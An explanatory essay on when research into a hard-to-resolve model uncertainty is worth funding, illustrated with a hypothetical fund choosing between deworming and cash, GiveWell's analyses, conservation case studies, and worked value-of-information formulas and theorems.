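# When is it worth researching a model uncertainty that is impractical to resolve?

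## The question and the argument behind it

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which model correctly describes how some part of the world works. Health services face it when they decide whether to pay for a drug, and governments face it when they set limits on emissions, because both rely on forecasts from models and more than one model is defensible. Research can sometimes settle which model is right, but often it can't with the money and time available, and the decision-maker then has to judge whether the question is still worth studying. Decision theorists approach this through the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. A study has value in this sense only if it could change what someone does, though curiosity may also justify it.

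### A fund with two models

Suppose a charitable fund can afford either to give every schoolchild in a region tablets that kill intestinal worms or to give cash to poor families. The fund has good evidence on what cash does. Its evidence on the tablets comes from a single long trial in a district where worms were unusually common. The treated children in that trial earned considerably more as adults, but the region where the fund would work has far fewer worms.

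On one model of the harm worms do, treatment helps proportionally less when there are fewer worms, but the tablets are so cheap that they still do more good than giving the same money as cash. On the other model, worms hold a child back only when the infection is heavier than some threshold. Few children in the region are above it, so the tablets do almost nothing and the fund should give cash. Both models predict a large benefit in the district of the old trial, so its result doesn't show which model is right. A new trial in the region would take more than ten years, and the fund has to spend the money this year.

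The charity evaluator GiveWell described a messier version of this problem in 2016. Mass deworming cost between 50 cents and a dollar per person, and the case for it rested heavily on one trial in western Kenya, whose ten-year follow-up had found very large effects on income. Infections in that trial were four to five times as high as in the places where the recommended charities worked, even before allowing for floods that had made them worse. GiveWell knew of no evidence ruling out a threshold of infection below which deworming has little benefit. After its staff cut the measured effect to one or two per cent of its original size, they still estimated that deworming was roughly five to ten times as cost-effective as giving cash. That estimate averages a small chance of an enormous benefit with a large chance of little or none.

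The infection data in GiveWell's *How thin the reed?* (2017) show how much the choice of model matters. Hookworm infected 81% of the children tested in the Kenyan trial, against an estimated 24% in the areas served by one of the charities, and the average egg count was 568 per gram of stool in the trial against 115 in those areas. If benefit is proportional to egg count, about a fifth of the trial's effect remains. But simulations in the same post suggest that cutting hookworm prevalence from about 80% to 40% could leave almost no child with a serious infection. The post concludes that egg counts are the better guide, but acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what a "serious" infection is for this purpose.

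GiveWell kept recommending deworming for several years without waiting for the answer, then removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities in August 2022. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* attributes the change to a new criterion, a high likelihood of significant impact, rather than to a new trial. In May 2025 GiveWell was still recommending a $1.4 million grant for deworming.

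### Models, parameters and chance

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the value of a quantity in a model that one takes as given. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) includes a simplified model of bednets in Uganda that has this kind of uncertainty. The model multiplies the number of children reached by their risk of dying from malaria and by the share of those deaths that nets prevent, then makes some adjustments. GiveWell put the 25th and 75th percentiles at 0.3% and 0.9% for the yearly risk of death, and at 45% and 58% for the share prevented. Combined with the other inputs, these ranges imply that the programme is between 7 and 27 times as good as cash, with a best guess of 18. An analyst can use Monte Carlo simulation to draw thousands of random values from such ranges and plot the results. As GiveWell acknowledges, the spread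 of those results does not reflect the possibility that the formula itself is wrong.

That possibility is model uncertainty, also called structural uncertainty. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, trace it to a lack of understanding of the system, which may leave several plausible formulations or no adequate one. Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, call the first situation model ambiguity, where the right model is in the set under consideration but the decision-maker does not know which it is, and the second misspecification, where the right model may not be in the set. The fund's choice between proportional harm and a threshold is a case of ambiguity. If harm actually depends on the species of worm and not on the total load, both of the fund's models are misspecified.

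Whether an uncertainty is about the model or a parameter depends partly on how the analyst writes the model down. Let *w* be a child's worm load, *t* a threshold and *b* the benefit per unit of load above it, so that the benefit of treatment is *b* × max(0, *w* − *t*). Setting *t* to zero gives the proportional model and any higher value gives a threshold model, so the fund's doubt about which model is right becomes doubt about the value of *t*. Ghirri and colleagues use "model" and "parametric" uncertainty as synonyms. But rewriting the models this way adds no evidence. Walker and colleagues warn that an analyst can tune a model with many parameters to fit past data very well without improving its forecasts, if those data carry too little information about some of the parameters.

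Chance variation is a third kind of uncertainty, which remains even when the distribution is known perfectly. Walker and colleagues borrow an example about the weights of newborn babies. Someone could compile the exact distribution of weights for every child born in Washington, D.C. in a given year and still be unable to say what a baby picked at random from it weighs. Hogervorst, Vreman and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty management in regulatory and health technology assessment decision-making on drugs*, class this variation as something analysts can measure and display but cannot reduce. It is also the least troublesome kind for the fund, because luck largely averages out over many thousands of children, whereas a wrong model is wrong for all of them at once. Walker and colleagues admit that in practice it can be hard to tell how much of an observed spread is due to chance and how much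 to ignorance.

### What makes a test impractical

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. His examples are unanswerable for different reasons, and anyone deciding whether to fund research needs to know which reason applies.

Some tests are impossible. Weinberg took the calculated probability of a catastrophic reactor accident to be around one in ten million per reactor per year, a figure engineers would calculate from chains of component failures. Checking it directly would mean building, say, 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even then, one would expect only a single accident, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Other tests are possible but unethical. A randomised trial of treatment for acute malnutrition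 would leave some malnourished children untreated, so GiveWell relies on non-randomised evidence, which it discounts steeply because it suspects an upward bias.

A test can also be permissible but too large to carry out. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, about the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies of the time accepted for part of the public, would raise the rate by half of one per cent. Weinberg estimated that detecting so small a rise would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level and 195 million at 60%. The assumption that the effect is proportional to the dose is itself a model uncertainty, and an indirect test of it may be practical even when a direct one is not. Experiments comparing X-rays with more strongly ionising radiation suggested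 that at low doses the effect grows with the square of the dose, which would make it much smaller, though Weinberg called them suggestive, not definitive.

The main obstacle in the deworming case is delay. In 2016 GiveWell considered recommending money for a new trial to repeat the Kenyan one. It expected to wait ten years or more for relevant results, by which time the largest health funders might be paying for deworming in full, leaving GiveWell no decision to make. The trial was also likely to be extremely expensive, because it would have needed a very large number of participants. One way to shorten the wait is to follow up people who are already in a trial and measure something that shows sooner than adult income. In February 2022 GiveWell recommended a grant of $111,856 to plan such a follow-up, covering biological outcomes and cognitive development (GiveWell, *University of Washington*,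 2022). How much these measurements would reveal about earnings twenty years later is a separate question.

Some uncertainties are impractical to resolve because nobody agrees on how to measure the thing in dispute. To rank a programme that prevents deaths against one that raises incomes, a fund has to decide how much income is worth as much as a life, and GiveWell's *How uncertain is our cost-effectiveness analysis?* describes such weights as largely subjective. Even a perfect trial of both programmes would measure only their effects on deaths and incomes, which isn't enough to rank them. Surveys can show what weights people would choose, but they can't determine whether a fund should adopt those weights.

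Finally, the data that researchers can obtain may fit all of the rival models. Ghirri and colleagues give the example of economic damage from global warming, where several models describe how damage rises with temperature and the observations are often not enough to single one out. Policy models typically have to forecast conditions that nobody has yet observed, and two models can agree closely over the range of the record but give different forecasts beyond it. A larger sample of the same data helps little with this problem. The fund's trial has it, and would still have it with ten times as many children if they all came from the same heavily infected district.

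Some of these obstacles are temporary. A letter to the journal *Minerva* replying to Weinberg, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science inherently cannot answer with questions it cannot answer with current knowledge. Weinberg's own article contains an example of a temporary obstacle. He supposed that many problems in social science had needed more manpower than was available until large computers arrived. A fund that writes off a question as impractical is forecasting methods and prices, and its forecast can be wrong.

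### The argument in five premises

People who argue for research on a hard question often infer that the research is valuable simply because the uncertainty is important. GiveWell came close to this argument in a 2017 post. Charities and governments were spending tens of millions a year on mass deworming, and research into where it works best would cost a small fraction of that sum and might multiply the value of all that spending. But GiveWell conceded in the same post that the benefits that dominate the calculation appear only as the children grow up, and that research on them tends to take a long time. A great deal can depend on which model is true even when no feasible study would help a funder choose better. The inference from importance to value therefore requires five premises.

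1. *Some answer would change a decision.* A fund that would buy the tablets under either model has no use for the answer, and Hogervorst and colleagues accordingly treat a gap in knowledge as relevant only if it bears on the decision at hand.

2. *Feasible research could move beliefs far enough to change it.* The studies within reach may be too weak to reverse a ranking, and Walker and colleagues point out that research can even increase uncertainty, by revealing complications that nobody had suspected.

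3. *The chance of that, in time, justifies the cost.* Someone could accept that a trial might change the fund's mind and still think the odds too long, or the wait too great, when the same money would treat children now.

4. *No available policy makes the answer unnecessary.* An engineer unsure how a new alloy will behave can make the part stronger than it probably needs to be, as Weinberg observed, and a fund may likewise find a robust option, which does acceptably well whichever model is true, or an adaptive policy, which it revises by a stated rule as observations come in.

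5. *The probabilities used in judging all this can be trusted.* To apply the other premises the fund must say how likely each model is and how likely a study is to tell them apart, yet Ghirri and colleagues see no reason to expect that a decision-maker can put sharp probabilities on rival models, and some philosophers hold that we are often clueless, with no justified view on which of two actions has the better overall consequences.

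## What a complete answer would be worth

The first premise, that some answer would change a decision, is the easiest to test because it doesn't require designing a study. The fund only has to work out how much better it should expect to do if it learned which model is right before choosing than if it chose today. This difference is the value of perfect information. Real studies usually leave some doubt, and none can be worth more to the decision than a complete answer.

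Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) as part of a general method for deciding whether to pay for a sample. Ronald Howard applied it in *Information Value Theory* (1966) to a firm that is bidding for a contract and doesn't know its own costs or the lowest rival bid. He asked how much it would be worth to the firm to learn only the rival bid.

Let *d* stand for an option, *θ* for everything the decision-maker is unsure about, and *U*(*d*, *θ*) for the payoff of the option when *θ* is the truth. E means the average over *θ*, weighted by probability. The value of perfect information is then

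EVPI = E[max over *d* of *U*(*d*, *θ*)] − max over *d* of E[*U*(*d*, *θ*)]

In the second term, the fund chooses now, so it averages the payoff of each option and takes the option with the best average. In the first term, the fund learns *θ* before it chooses, so it takes the best option for each possible value of *θ*. It still has to average over those values because it doesn't yet know which one it will learn. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, write the same formula with losses to minimise, which changes only the signs.

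### The fund's numbers

The following numbers are invented. The fund gives a probability of 0.3 to model 1, in which harm is proportional to the worm load, and 0.7 to model 2, in which there is a threshold. Option A is cash and option B is tablets. Payoffs are benefit minus the cost of the grant, in arbitrary units, so a programme that does almost nothing has a negative payoff.

| | Model 1 (probability 0.3) | Model 2 (probability 0.7) | Expected payoff |
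|---|---|---|---|
| A: cash | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: tablets | 40 | −10 | 5 |
| Best option once the model is known | 40 (tablets) | 10 (cash) | 19 |

If the fund chooses now, it should give cash, which has an expected payoff of 10, compared with 5 for tablets. If it knew which model was right, it would buy tablets under model 1 and give cash under model 2, for an expected payoff of 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19. The value of perfect information is therefore 9. All of that value comes from the possibility that model 1 is right, in which case the fund switches to tablets and gains 30. If model 2 is right, the fund gives cash, as it would have anyway. A study that would cost more than 9 units can be ruled out at this point, however good its design.

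Now suppose that cash has a payoff of 45 instead of 10. The fund is as unsure about worms as before, and the payoff of the tablets still varies by 50 units depending on the model. But cash now beats tablets even if model 1 is true. The fund expects 45 with or without the answer, so the answer is worth nothing. The fund therefore has no reason to pay for a trial, even though nobody knows whether the tablets work here and the difference is large.

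Between these two cases the value falls gradually. It is 6 when cash pays 20 and 3 when cash pays 30. It is highest, at 10.5, when cash pays 5 and the fund has no preference between the options beforehand. If cash pays 10 again and the fund raises its probability for model 1, the value of the answer rises to a peak of 12 at a probability of 0.4, where the fund again has no preference. At 0.5, where the fund is most unsure which model is right, the value is back down to 10.

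In this example, making the worst outcome worse doesn't change what the answer is worth. If the tablets lost 1,000 units under model 2, the answer would still be worth 9, because a fund without the answer gives cash and never risks the loss. A measure of importance based on the spread of possible outcomes, however, would rise about twentyfold.

An answer is also worth little if the decision-maker can't act on it. Kuwayama (2021), in *Value of Science 105*, imagines a costly and highly accurate system for predicting asteroid collisions. The uncertainty is large and the stakes are extremely high, but the prediction would benefit society little if nobody could deflect the asteroid or otherwise prepare for it.

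### One unknown at a time

Most decisions involve several unknowns at once, and a study usually bears on only one or two of them. The value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning one quantity, *φ*, exactly, while everything else stays uncertain:

EVPPI(*φ*) = E over *φ* of [max over *d* of E(*U*(*d*, *θ*) given *φ*)] − max over *d* of E[*U*(*d*, *θ*)]

The fund learns *φ*, recalculates the average payoff of each option over whatever it still doesn't know, and picks the best. As Jackson and colleagues note, the result is an upper bound on the value of any data that inform only *φ*. It's therefore the figure to compute when a particular uncertainty looks impractical to resolve.

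Suppose the fund were also unsure about cash, and thought it equally likely to yield 0 or 20 whichever worm model is right. The average is still 10, so the fund would still give cash if it had to choose now. Learning only the worm model is worth 9, as before. Learning only what cash yields is worth 2.5. The fund would stay with cash if the answer were 20, but if it were 0 it would switch to tablets and expect 5 instead of nothing. Learning both is also worth 9, because once the fund knows the worm model, it knows what to do whatever cash yields.

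The two separate values add up to 11.5, which is more than the value of knowing everything. An analyst who ranks research proposals by their separate values therefore can't assume that funding the top two will deliver the sum. The order of research can also matter, because answering an easy question may remove the need to answer a hard one.

### Good's theorem

In these examples the value of the answer was sometimes zero but never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that no free observation, complete or partial, has negative value if the person making it is an ideal Bayesian. Such a person assigns a probability to every relevant possibility, revises those probabilities by conditioning on what they learn, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

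Good was responding to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells it with Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that a champion jockey will ride him, and another given a longer list of facts. If probability is just a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both figures are correct, and it's unclear why a gambler should prefer the second. Good answered that the gambler should expect to do at least as well by using the second figure. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the proof in the 1920s without publishing it, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

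The proof rests on the order of two operations. For each possible result *k* of an observation and each option *j*, let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the payoff of the option given that result, multiplied by the probability of the result. Someone who looks first takes the best option for each result and then adds up. Someone who chooses blind adds up first and then takes the best single option. But a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums:

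Σ over *k* of [max over *j* of *g*(*k*, *j*)] ≥ max over *j* of [Σ over *k* of *g*(*k*, *j*)]

In the fund's case, the observation shows which model is true. Under model 1, cash contributes 0.3 × 10 = 3 and tablets contribute 12. Under model 2, cash contributes 7 and tablets contribute −7. Looking first gives 12 + 7 = 19, while choosing without looking gives the larger of 3 + 7 = 10 and 12 − 7 = 5. The two sides are equal only when one option is best after every possible result, so the theorem contains the first premise. Evidence has positive value for an ideal Bayesian exactly when some possible result would make them do better by choosing differently.

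The gain is only in expectation, and a particular result may still mislead. A result may also leave the fund less certain than before and still be useful. If a finding raised the probability of model 1 from 0.3 to 0.5, the fund would be less sure about worms, but tablets would then have an expected payoff of 15, compared with 10 for cash.

The theorem applies to a real organisation only as far as its assumptions hold. "Free" has to mean without any cost, including the time and lost opportunities that Ahmed and Salow list alongside money in *Don't Look Now*. Hardly any research is free in that sense, and the theorem gives no reason to undertake a ten-year trial. The observation must also leave the thing observed unchanged, unlike in a film Skyrms recalls in *The Value of Knowledge*, where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is.

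Another assumption is that the person expects to reason well afterwards. This fails for Skyrms's example of a prisoner who believes that his captor will make him draw the opposite conclusion from whatever he sees. In a milder case, a fund might do better if its trustees never saw one spectacular trial, because they would take the result at face value and ignore how much more common worms were where the trial took place.

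Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. Before choosing a book, the reader could find out for free who the villain is, but would then enjoy the novel less and take the biography. Knowing the answer changes the payoff, and the proof of the theorem assumes it doesn't. A commenter on the post replied that reading the novel knowing the villain and reading it without knowing are different acts, so the reader is not making the same choice with more information.

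Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case. Someone can choose whether to look at an unmarked clock whose single hand has sixty possible positions. If they look, they can only tell where the hand is to within one position on either side. If it points to 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so they will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is even, and they will lose. If the hand is at an even position, they will bet on odd and lose again. They can foresee that they will lose either way, so they should refuse to look. The example works only if people can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is, which philosophers dispute. The theorem can also fail when a person's probabilities are imprecise. None of these cases gives a fund much reason to avoid an ordinary trial, whose result it can read in a table.

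### Koalas and foxes

Ecologists have calculated the value of perfect information for real management decisions. Maxwell, Rhodes and colleagues (2015), in *How much is new information worth?*, studied a declining koala population in south-eastern Queensland. Du Toit (2014), in *A dilemma in conservation practice*, reports that urban growth had broken up the koalas' habitat, and that vehicle collisions, dog attacks and stress-related disease had raised their death rate. The managers were unsure about the koalas' survival and fecundity rates, and about how habitat cover affects the threats that kill them. They could commission studies of these questions or spend the money on protecting koalas.

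Maxwell and colleagues expressed the managers' doubts as alternative hypotheses and put each one into a matrix model, a standard population model that projects numbers from survival and reproduction rates. For each hypothesis, they calculated how fast the population would grow if managers dealt with the threats optimally. To express this in money, as Bennett (2018) explains, they estimated what optimal management would cost with current information and with the uncertainties resolved.

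Across a range of budgets, they concluded that managers should spend no more than 1.7% of the total on resolving these uncertainties. For a programme with a million dollars, that is at most $17,000, even for complete and certain answers. Some ways of protecting koalas were so much more cost-efficient than others that the best plan hardly depended on which hypothesis was true, which is the same reason the fund's answer was worthless when cash paid 45. When the actions had similar cost efficiencies, the value of information was up to forty times higher.

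Du Toit also suggests that managers who don't know how cost-efficient their options are could assume that the options are equal, and that the value of more information should then be high. But not knowing how two options compare seems a poor reason to think that they are close. Even when two options have the same expected payoff, investigating them is worthwhile only if one might turn out to be better. If tablets had a payoff of 10 under both models, as cash does, the fund could pick either and would gain nothing from a trial.

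The koala result also depends on the list of hypotheses. All of them were versions of one population model, and the calculation would have missed any possibility outside the list that reverses the ranking of the actions. So the 1.7% is an upper limit on the value of resolving the uncertainties the managers had named.

Nicol, Brazill-Boast and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity*, reached a very different result on a much larger scale. They studied 20 threats, including feral cats, foxes, invasive plants and frequent fires, which together affect 976 threatened species and ecological communities in New South Wales. They sorted the species and communities into 60 groups. They invited 261 experts to make estimates, and 66 did. For each threat and group, the experts estimated how likely the best current management was to control the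 threat, and how likely the species were to persist over the next hundred years with and without it.

The decision in each case was whether to manage the threat or do nothing. Let *b*₁ be the probability that a typical species persists with management and *b*₀ the probability without it. Managers who act on current knowledge can expect a gain of max(0, E[*b*₁ − *b*₀]), while managers who know the truth can expect E[max(0, *b*₁ − *b*₀)]. The first gain averaged 3.3 percentage points per species and the second averaged 12.6. The difference of 9.3 points is the value of perfect information, and it was almost three times the expected gain from acting on current knowledge.

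That average covers two kinds of uncertainty that were not equally worth resolving. Learning exactly how well management controls a threat had almost no value. Shooting or poisoning foxes might remove most of them or only a few, but in this analysis it could never leave more foxes than doing nothing, so managers would go ahead either way. Learning how species respond to management was worth about 6 points per species, because the experts thought that some might fare worse with management than without it. Learning how species would fare if managers did nothing was worth about the same.

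Nicol and colleagues acknowledge that the first of these results arises partly because they compared management with doing nothing. They also assumed that managers could afford to act, which makes "always manage" a safer rule than it is with a limited budget. For nearly all the species affected by rats on Lord Howe Island, for example, control was predicted to help only if it was more than about 80% to 96% effective, probably because any surviving rats would recolonise the island. If the money for the campaign could protect something else, a manager would very much want to know whether control would be that effective.

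The large values also need care. For frequent fire the value of perfect information was 14.8 points per species, the highest of all the threats, although the expected benefit of managing fire was negligible for most groups. If an expert has no idea what will happen and treats all values of *b*₁ and *b*₀ between 0 and 1 as equally likely and independent, the expected benefit of management is exactly zero and the value of perfect information is one sixth, or 16.7 points. The estimate for fire is not far below that, and it reflects how little the single expert who provided it could rule out. Nicol and colleagues defend it by arguing that other research documents the same uncertainty and that fire affects a very large number of species, 972 by their count.

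They also describe uncertainty about fire as notoriously hard to reduce, and they left the cost of research out of the analysis. Managers may therefore be least able to get an answer about fire, the threat for which it would be worth most. For the koalas, even a complete answer would have been worth little.

### Later decisions and knowledge for its own sake

A scientist might object that this is too narrow a way to value research. The fund may have no use for the answer today but need it in ten years, and other people may need it sooner. Before turning to decisions, Skyrms also allows that knowledge may be an end in itself.

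The formula also covers later decisions. Suppose cash yields 45 this year, so the answer is useless now, but the fund thinks it has an even chance of facing the original choice later, with cash yielding 10. The answer is then worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, less any discount the fund applies for the delay. If ten other funds of the same size face the original choice and would act on a published result, their gains of 9 each also count for anyone who cares about the children and not only about one fund's accounts. GiveWell made this kind of argument when it said that research on deworming could multiply the value of other people's spending.

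Later decisions matter most when acting now would close them off. Economists use the term quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment and traces to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Du Toit's example of a conservation dilemma is the trade in rhino horn. Some conservationists want to keep the ban on it, and others think a regulated market supplied by farms would reduce the pressure on wild rhinos. Nobody knows whether a legal market would work. A government that burns its stockpile of horn to raise public awareness can't sell that horn if later evidence supports a legal market, so waiting has a value that a comparison of this year's payoffs would omit.

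Unforeseen uses are harder to include. An analyst can add a rough allowance for them, and the history of science gives some reason to make it more than zero. But almost any research might have unforeseen uses, so the possibility supports spending on research in general. It favours a study of worm thresholds over some other study only if there is reason to expect more unforeseen uses from the worm study.

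Knowledge sought for its own sake needs a different measure of value. Jackson and colleagues provide one in their work on HIV in London, where the immediate aim was to estimate how common the infection is, not to choose between policies. They treat the estimate as the decision and the square of its error as the loss. Perfect information about the quantity is then worth its variance, a measure of how uncertain it is. Taroni, writing on how to evaluate evidence, likewise counts a lower expected error as a benefit of using all the available information, separate from the gain in expected utility.

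On this measure, the answer about worms is worth something to the fund no matter how much cash pays. If the fund scores model 1 as 1 when true and 0 when false, the variance at a probability of 0.3 is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, whether cash pays 45 or 10. This is the only measure on which uncertainty alone guarantees that an answer has value.

The 0.21 is an amount of squared error, not of benefit to children. To compare it with the price of a trial, the fund must decide how much benefit it would give up for a given improvement in accuracy, and the formula doesn't provide that rate. A high enough rate would justify any study. A university or a science academy may reasonably set the rate well above zero, but a fund whose donors gave money to help poor children has less freedom to do so.

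Placing a high value on understanding for its own sake does little to justify researching questions that are impractical to resolve. Someone who wants such understanding and has a limited budget will usually get more of it from questions that a cheap study can settle. They would prefer the ten-year trial only if they thought that knowing about worm thresholds was worth far more, as knowledge, than the answers to all the easier questions that the same money would cover.

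## What a partial answer would be worth

The complete answer would be worth 9 units to the fund, but no real study can guarantee it. A trial may favor the wrong model, or it may fail and give no result. The second premise of the argument is that some feasible study could shift the fund's beliefs enough to change its choice. The value of sample information measures how much running a particular study first is expected to improve a decision, allowing for any doubt the study would leave.

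Heath (2021), in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation*, defines it for health services that are choosing between treatments. Let *X* stand for the data that the study will produce, which nobody has seen yet. Then

EVSI = E over *X* of [max over *d* of E(*U*(*d*, *θ*) given *X*)] − max over *d* of E[*U*(*d*, *θ*)]

This is the formula for learning a single quantity *φ* exactly, with the study's data *X* in place of *φ*.

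To compare this value with the cost of the study, Heath multiplies the value per patient by the number of patients the decision affects each year and by the number of years before somebody revisits it. Subtracting the cost of the study gives its expected net benefit. A study with a negative expected net benefit isn't worth running, and a funder choosing among several designs should prefer the one with the highest.

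### Hints and long shots

Suppose a study names one of the fund's two models as the true one, and is right with probability *q* whichever model is true. If it names model 2, the fund gives cash, as it would have anyway. If it names model 1, the fund may switch to tablets. The study correctly names model 1 with probability 0.3 × *q*, and switching then gains 30 units. It wrongly names model 1 with probability 0.7 × (1 − *q*), and switching then loses 20. The expected gain from following the study is therefore

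0.3 × *q* × 30 − 0.7 × (1 − *q*) × 20 = 23*q* − 14

When this is negative, the fund does better to ignore the study, which is then worth nothing.

| Accuracy of the study (*q*) | Probability of model 1 after the study names it | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |

Tablets have a better expected payoff than cash only if the probability of model 1 is above 0.4. A study with an accuracy of 0.6 can raise that probability from 0.3 to at most 0.39, so the fund gives cash whatever the result, and the study has no value for this decision even if it is free. A study has value here only if its accuracy is above 14/23, or about 0.61.

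By contrast, a study that gives the complete answer with probability *s* and otherwise gives nothing is worth 9*s* units, provided the fund can tell which has happened. There is no threshold to pass, so even a 1% chance of the answer is worth 0.09 units.

If this all-or-nothing study succeeds one time in five, someone who tosses a coin whenever it fails will name the true model 60% of the time, as often as the weak study does. The all-or-nothing study is still worth 1.8, while the weak study is worth nothing, because the fund knows when the all-or-nothing study has failed and can disregard it, but can't tell when the weak study is wrong.

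So an uncertainty can be "impractical to resolve" in two different ways. A trial that probably won't finish, but would be decisive if it did, is worth the full value multiplied by its chance of finishing. An indirect measurement that is sure to give a slight hint may be worth nothing. Many trials can have both problems, a risk of not finishing and an imperfect result if they do. A trial with an even chance of finishing, and an accuracy of 0.8 if it does, is worth 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.2.

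Weak studies can also be worth more together than separately. Two independent studies with an accuracy of 0.6 are jointly worth 1 unit, although each alone is worth nothing, because the probability of model 1 rises to 0.49 if both favour it. A funder who would pay for the second study therefore shouldn't reject the first for being worth nothing alone. But the studies' errors must be independent. If both studies followed children from the same heavily infected district, a source of error in one would probably affect the other.

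Even a valuable study will often leave the decision unchanged. The fund's study with an accuracy of 0.8 has a 62% chance of indicating model 2, which would leave the grant as it was. In *Beyond expected values*, Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023) calculated this risk for a disease test that managers could run at a site before moving frogs there. The test would add about 10 frogs to the population on average. It has a 60% chance of changing the plan, which would add about 17 frogs, and a 40% chance of changing nothing.

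They suggest that the 40% might deter a cautious manager. But the average already allows for it, and counting it again makes sense only if a wasted test does harm beyond its price, for example by delaying the move. A study can also be very likely to change a decision without improving it much. Their other case, a trial release of turtles, had a 94% chance of improving the design of the main release but would raise expected survival by only 3%.

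### When a little evidence is worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave a general account of the fund's problem with weak studies in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). They imagined a dial that controls how informative a signal is, with zero meaning pure noise. Under certain conditions, the slope of the signal's value is zero at that setting, so turning the dial up slightly adds almost no value. If the signal is useful at any setting, its value must then rise at an increasing rate over some range. Most goods are worth less per unit the more of them one has, but each added unit of information can at first be worth more than the last.

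*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) sets out the conditions for the original theorem, which covers a finite number of possible truths and signals. As the amount of information rises from zero, the probability of each signal and the best choice must both change smoothly. At zero, one option must be best whatever the signal.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains the result for someone with a short list of options. Each option is best over a range of beliefs, so evidence too weak to move someone's belief out of its current range is worth nothing to them. For the fund, cash is best whenever the probability of model 1 is between 0 and 0.4, and the fund's current probability of 0.3 is well inside that range.

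The result also holds for many choices that people can adjust by small amounts. Someone who reports a probability and is penalized by the squared error will adjust the report in response to even slight evidence. But if the evidence moves the probability up or down by 0.01 with equal chances, the expected penalty falls by only 0.0001. If it moves the probability by 0.1 instead, the expected penalty falls by 0.01, which is a hundred times as much.

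Radner and Stiglitz concluded that people won't buy information in small quantities. GiveWell reasoned similarly about the size of a malaria trial it is funding in Malawi. The trial compares drugs that prevent malaria, given alone and in combination to about 7,000 young children. One of them is a cheap drug to which the parasite has become widely resistant in the region. John Macke, a senior researcher at GiveWell, explained that the last two large trials of this drug in East Africa couldn't distinguish its effect from zero. It might have cut malaria by 30% or not at all.

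The new trial should be able to detect a reduction of 15% or 20%, roughly the effect at which Macke thinks the drug would be worth buying. A smaller trial would be cheaper, but it wouldn't change GiveWell's decision if it didn't narrow the range of possible effects.

### When a little evidence is worth a lot

A single observation can supply most of the value of a complete answer. Suppose someone sticks chewing gum to one face of a coin and offers a gambler a $12 bet that pays $24 if the coin lands gum side down. The gambler doesn't know how the gum affects the coin and treats every probability of that outcome from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The bet's expected profit is then zero.

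The gambler should pay up to $2 to see one flip before deciding whether to bet. If the coin lands gum side down, the probability of its doing so again rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the bet has an expected profit of 24 × 2/3 − 12 = $4. If it lands the other way, the gambler declines the bet. Each result has a probability of 1/2, so the flip is worth $4 × 1/2 = $2. Knowing the coin's exact bias would be worth $3, so one flip provides two thirds of the value of perfect information.

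The flip is valuable partly because the gambler starts out indifferent, so any evidence in favour of the bet would change the decision, and partly because the gambler knows very little, so one flip moves the probability a long way. If the stake were $16 instead of $12, a favourable flip would only bring the bet to break-even, so the flip would be worth nothing, although knowing the exact bias would still be worth $1.33.

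The same thing happens to the fund if it starts with a probability of 0.4 for model 1, which leaves it with no preference between the options. The study with an accuracy of 0.6, which was worthless before, is now worth 2.4 units. Chade and Schlee use an example of this type to show that Radner and Stiglitz's result can fail when more than one option is best at the outset.

Long shots are another exception. In another example from Chade and Schlee, the signal is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 if one hypothesis is true, and between *h* and 1 + *h* if the other is. A number below *h* or above 1 reveals which hypothesis is true, and any other number leaves beliefs unchanged. The chance of a revealing number rises in proportion to *h*, starting from zero, so even a small amount of this information has value. The fund's all-or-nothing study works the same way.

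Whitmeyer measures the amount of information in a study by how far the study can be expected to move beliefs, using any of a family of distance measures. A small amount of information always has some value if the decision-maker can pick the most useful study of a given size, but almost always has none if an adversary picks the least useful one.

One of these measures is the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. By this measure, the fund's study with an accuracy of 0.6 contains about as much information as a 2.8% chance of the complete answer. But the study is worth nothing, while the chance is worth 0.25. A funder that can afford only a little research on a question, and is far from changing its mind, should therefore prefer a small chance of a decisive result to a guaranteed hint.

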